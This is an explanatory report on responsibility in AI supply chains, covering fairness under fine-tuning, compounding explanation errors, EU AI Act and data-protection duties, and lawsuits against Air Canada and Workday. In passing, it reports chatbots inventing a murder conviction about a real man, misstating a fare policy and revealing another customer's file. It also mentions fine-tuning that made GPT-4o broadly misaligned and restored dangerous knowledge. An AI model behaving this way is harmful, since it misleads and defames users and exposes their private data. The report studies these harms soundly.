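A correction to a base model can restrict the companies that build on it. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) tested this with image classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. The classifiers had to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. The background, water or land, stood in for a characteristic such as sex or race, because it correlated with the kind of bird but should not have decided the answer.

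The researchers trained each base model to minimise

$$L=\text{prediction error}+\alpha\times\text{unfairness}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on fairness. They used three definitions of unfairness. One was the difference between the two backgrounds in how often the model gave a positive answer, and the others compared error rates. They then fine-tuned each base model on other photographs from the same collection, with a new $\alpha$ and sometimes a different definition. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

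A stronger fairness requirement in the base model made the downstream developer give up more accuracy to reach a given level of fairness. The upstream developer's choice of fairness definition also affected the result more than the downstream developer's choice did. Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, but the model then did worse on other goals.

A theorem for a simplified model shows how this can happen. The base model adds up features of the input with weights $w$, and fine-tuning replaces $w$ with new weights $r$ but leaves the features unchanged. Let $\varepsilon_p$ measure how much the base model's average output depends on a protected characteristic, and $\varepsilon_v$ how much the fine-tuned model's does. The downstream developer also wants a small $\eta_v$, which measures dependence on a second characteristic. Hopkins and colleagues proved that

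$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}C_5\leq\|r\|\leq\eta_v C_6$$

where $C_5$ and $C_6$ depend on the features, the weights and the kinds of fairness involved. Undoing the upstream requirement makes $\varepsilon_v$ large compared with $\varepsilon_p$, which requires large weights. For a given $C_6$, large weights in turn require a larger $\eta_v$, so the developer does worse on the second characteristic.

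Normal haemoglobin levels differ between men and women, so a tool for diagnosing anaemia should take sex into account. If the base model's developer had trained the model to ignore sex, the tool's developer might restore the connection between sex and haemoglobin levels but find it harder to treat age groups equally.

In both the theorem and the experiment, fine-tuning changes only the final layer and leaves the base model's features fixed. A company that can retrain the whole model can change those features too. Hopkins and colleagues do not see their result as an argument against addressing fairness upstream, because a developer who ignores fairness also makes a choice that affects later products.

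### How errors in explanations grow

Several companies may contribute to one hiring decision. One company's software extracts text from a CV, another's summarises the applicant's experience, and a third's scores the applicant. The last company may have to explain the score without being able to inspect its suppliers' models.

Hopkins and colleagues studied explanations that estimate how a small change in each input would alter the result. Each company explains its own model, then multiplies the effects by those in its supplier's explanation. If one more year of experience raises the rating from a supplier's model by 2 points, and each point raises the final score by 3, the extra year raises the score by 6. Errors in the two estimates also combine.

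Number the models from 1, the final product, to $d$, the furthest upstream. If $e_j$ is the average squared error in the explanation after model $j$, the theorem gives the limit

$$e_1\leq C_3^{\,d-1}e_d+C_4\left(1+C_3+\dots+C_3^{\,d-2}\right)$$

At each step, $C_3$ multiplies the error from upstream and $C_4$ adds new error. With invented values of $C_3=2$, $C_4=1$ and $e_d=1$, the limit on the error is 3 for a chain of two models and 31 for a chain of five. Hopkins and colleagues show that the limit is tight, so the error can grow this fast. But exponential growth requires $C_3$ to be greater than 1. At $C_3=0.5$, the limit for five models is only 1.9, and it never exceeds 2 however long the chain is. $C_3$ is higher when the models react strongly to their inputs and when the companies' estimates are noisy.

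The theorem makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The chain has no branches, and every model responds smoothly to small changes in its input.
- Each company's estimate contains random errors that average zero, have the same variance and are independent of everything upstream.
- The true explanations have a limited size, and the inputs to each model average zero.

The proof also assumes that all the errors have the same dimensions, but only to simplify the formula. Its assumptions fit language models poorly because text changes by whole words, and a supplier that wants to hide a flaw may make errors that all point in the same direction.

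Hopkins and colleagues also simulated branching chains, using small neural networks and artificial data. As the chains became longer or wider, the combined explanations agreed less with ones computed from direct access to the whole system. People who followed the combined explanations would have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. A company could avoid the problem by querying the whole chain itself, but this can take hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation.

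### Correcting at the source or in the application

The main argument for correcting a flaw at the source is that everyone who builds on the model benefits, including small companies that could not find the flaw themselves. The best evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, in which the effects of filtering lasted. An application's builder may also be unable to remove the flaw completely, since Steed and colleagues' pretrained toxicity classifier stayed biased after they corrected its fine-tuning data.

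The argument for correcting the application is that harm depends on use. Steed and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for this, since their fine-tuning data was enough to bias the occupation classifier. Some harms do not involve the base model's training. For example, when an insurer's chatbot shows one customer another's file, only the insurer can correct the access settings. An upstream correction may also be wrong for a particular use, as in the anaemia example.

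These positions conflict less if we ask whether the upstream developer can recognise the harm without knowing the application. Almost no product should reveal a private phone number from the pretraining text, so the base model's developer is best placed to remove it. Whether an answer should depend on a person's sex varies between products. Age bias in hiring needs work at both stages. The model's developer may be able to change the training examples that increased it, but an employer still has to test the tool on its own vacancies.

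### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties among companies that make general-purpose models, companies that build systems on them (both called "providers"), and organisations that use those systems ("deployers").

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content since 2 August 2025. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. None of the general duties sets a maximum rate of biased or false answers.

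A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model usually does not become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes. The threshold keeps the burden on small developers low, but computing is a poor measure of harm. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempt to restore dangerous knowledge used 300 million tokens, about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion used to train the model originally. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples.

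The Act's other rules depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan among the high-risk uses. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

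These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Chaturvedi and colleagues still give the original date for the listed uses, 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national oversight. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the delay did not change the 2 August 2026 start date for the Act's transparency duties, which include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

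A company that deploys another company's system can also take on a provider's duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that this happens when the deployer sells the system under its own name, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore have more duties than one that buys a dedicated hiring tool and uses it as instructed.

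The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to look for bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. Without such data, an employer may be unable to tell whether its tool treats groups differently.

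### Data protection and invented crimes

European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, but it is unclear how this requirement applies to a model that can generate false statements. In March 2025, the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, its answer described him as convicted of murdering two of his children and trying to murder a third. He had never been accused of any crime, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

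By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced this story about him. Noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model and that a general warning about mistakes did not excuse OpenAI. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model.

Deletion may be difficult because the accusation may not have appeared in any training document. The model could have combined real details about the man with a common kind of crime story. A web search can give the product better information, and a name filter can block the answer, but neither removes the model's tendency to make up claims. Whether the system counts as legally accurate therefore depends on whether the authority examines the model's weights or the product's answers.

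In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued an opinion that addressed unlawfully collected training data. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the risk that someone could extract personal data about people in its training text, or obtain it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The experiments on memorization are therefore relevant to whether a model is legally anonymous.

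The opinion considers three situations after unlawful training:

- If the same company trains and uses a model that still contains personal data, authorities must judge case by case whether the original violation also makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company uses such a model, it should make an appropriate check of whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the original violation should not affect the lawfulness of its later use. The law still applies to any new personal data that the product processes.

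Authorities can impose fines or order a developer to delete some or all of the data, or even the model. The possibility of a deletion order gives deployers a reason to investigate a model's origins before they buy it, though a small company can hardly check billions of documents.

### Responsibility in court

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates the person harmed, and prevention takes place before anyone is harmed. A court case may provide only one of these.

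In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A link to the correct policy did not help the airline, because customers had no reason to think one part of its website was more reliable than another.

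The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not order the airline to correct the chatbot. The decision shows that a company can be liable for its product's false statements, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release. The tribunal did not identify the chatbot's technology in its decision or consider whether a supplier should share the cost.

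*Mobley v. Workday* raises that question about suppliers. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software helped to reject applicants. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the age claim as a group. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports a 2026 ruling that claims under California law may also proceed because Workday is based in the state.

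No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. On 10 November 2026, the company asked the judge to reject nationwide class actions and break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its arguments. Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions and choose which features to switch on. Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. Workday also says there is no evidence that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined the age claim.

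Missing information makes it harder for both sides to prove their case. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data that Workday and others handed over did not include ages. The company also says that applicants reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These reports could suggest that the software made no difference, but they do not show how often each group of employers rejected older people.

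The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) describes the case as a test of whether companies that sell AI hiring tools can be held responsible for discrimination. If Workday is not held responsible, each applicant may have to prove what happened at each employer.

### What a deployer can learn about a model

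The AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it a description of its intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements, and of the type, origin and selection of its training data. Regulators can request more, including details of the training process and the computing used. Makers of free, open-source models may be exempt from both requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. Anyone can, however, inspect and test the weights of these open-source models.

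A hospital cannot learn from any of this whether one patient's records were in the training data, and an employer cannot learn how the model would rank its older applicants. The maker could not predict that ranking without knowing the vacancies and the instructions given to the model. A list of data sources also does not show which flaws post-training removed and which it only hid, and makers of commercial models rarely provide the base model or test results from each stage.

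A company may also know its direct supplier but not the suppliers behind it. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on a medical collection without knowing that the developer had already pretrained it on the same collection. If the hospital then tests the model on part of that collection, the results will look better than they should. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues call such connections hidden interactions and warn that they can make a model overconfident about the repeated data.

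Deployers can still learn a lot by testing the finished product. An employer can submit matched applications, a hospital can check answers against its guidelines, and an insurer can try to open another customer's file. They should repeat these tests whenever the supplier changes the model, which may happen without a new product name. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of changes, keep an old version available for comparison and report known flaws. A large hospital group may be able to insist on such terms, but a small clinic probably has to accept the supplier's standard contract.
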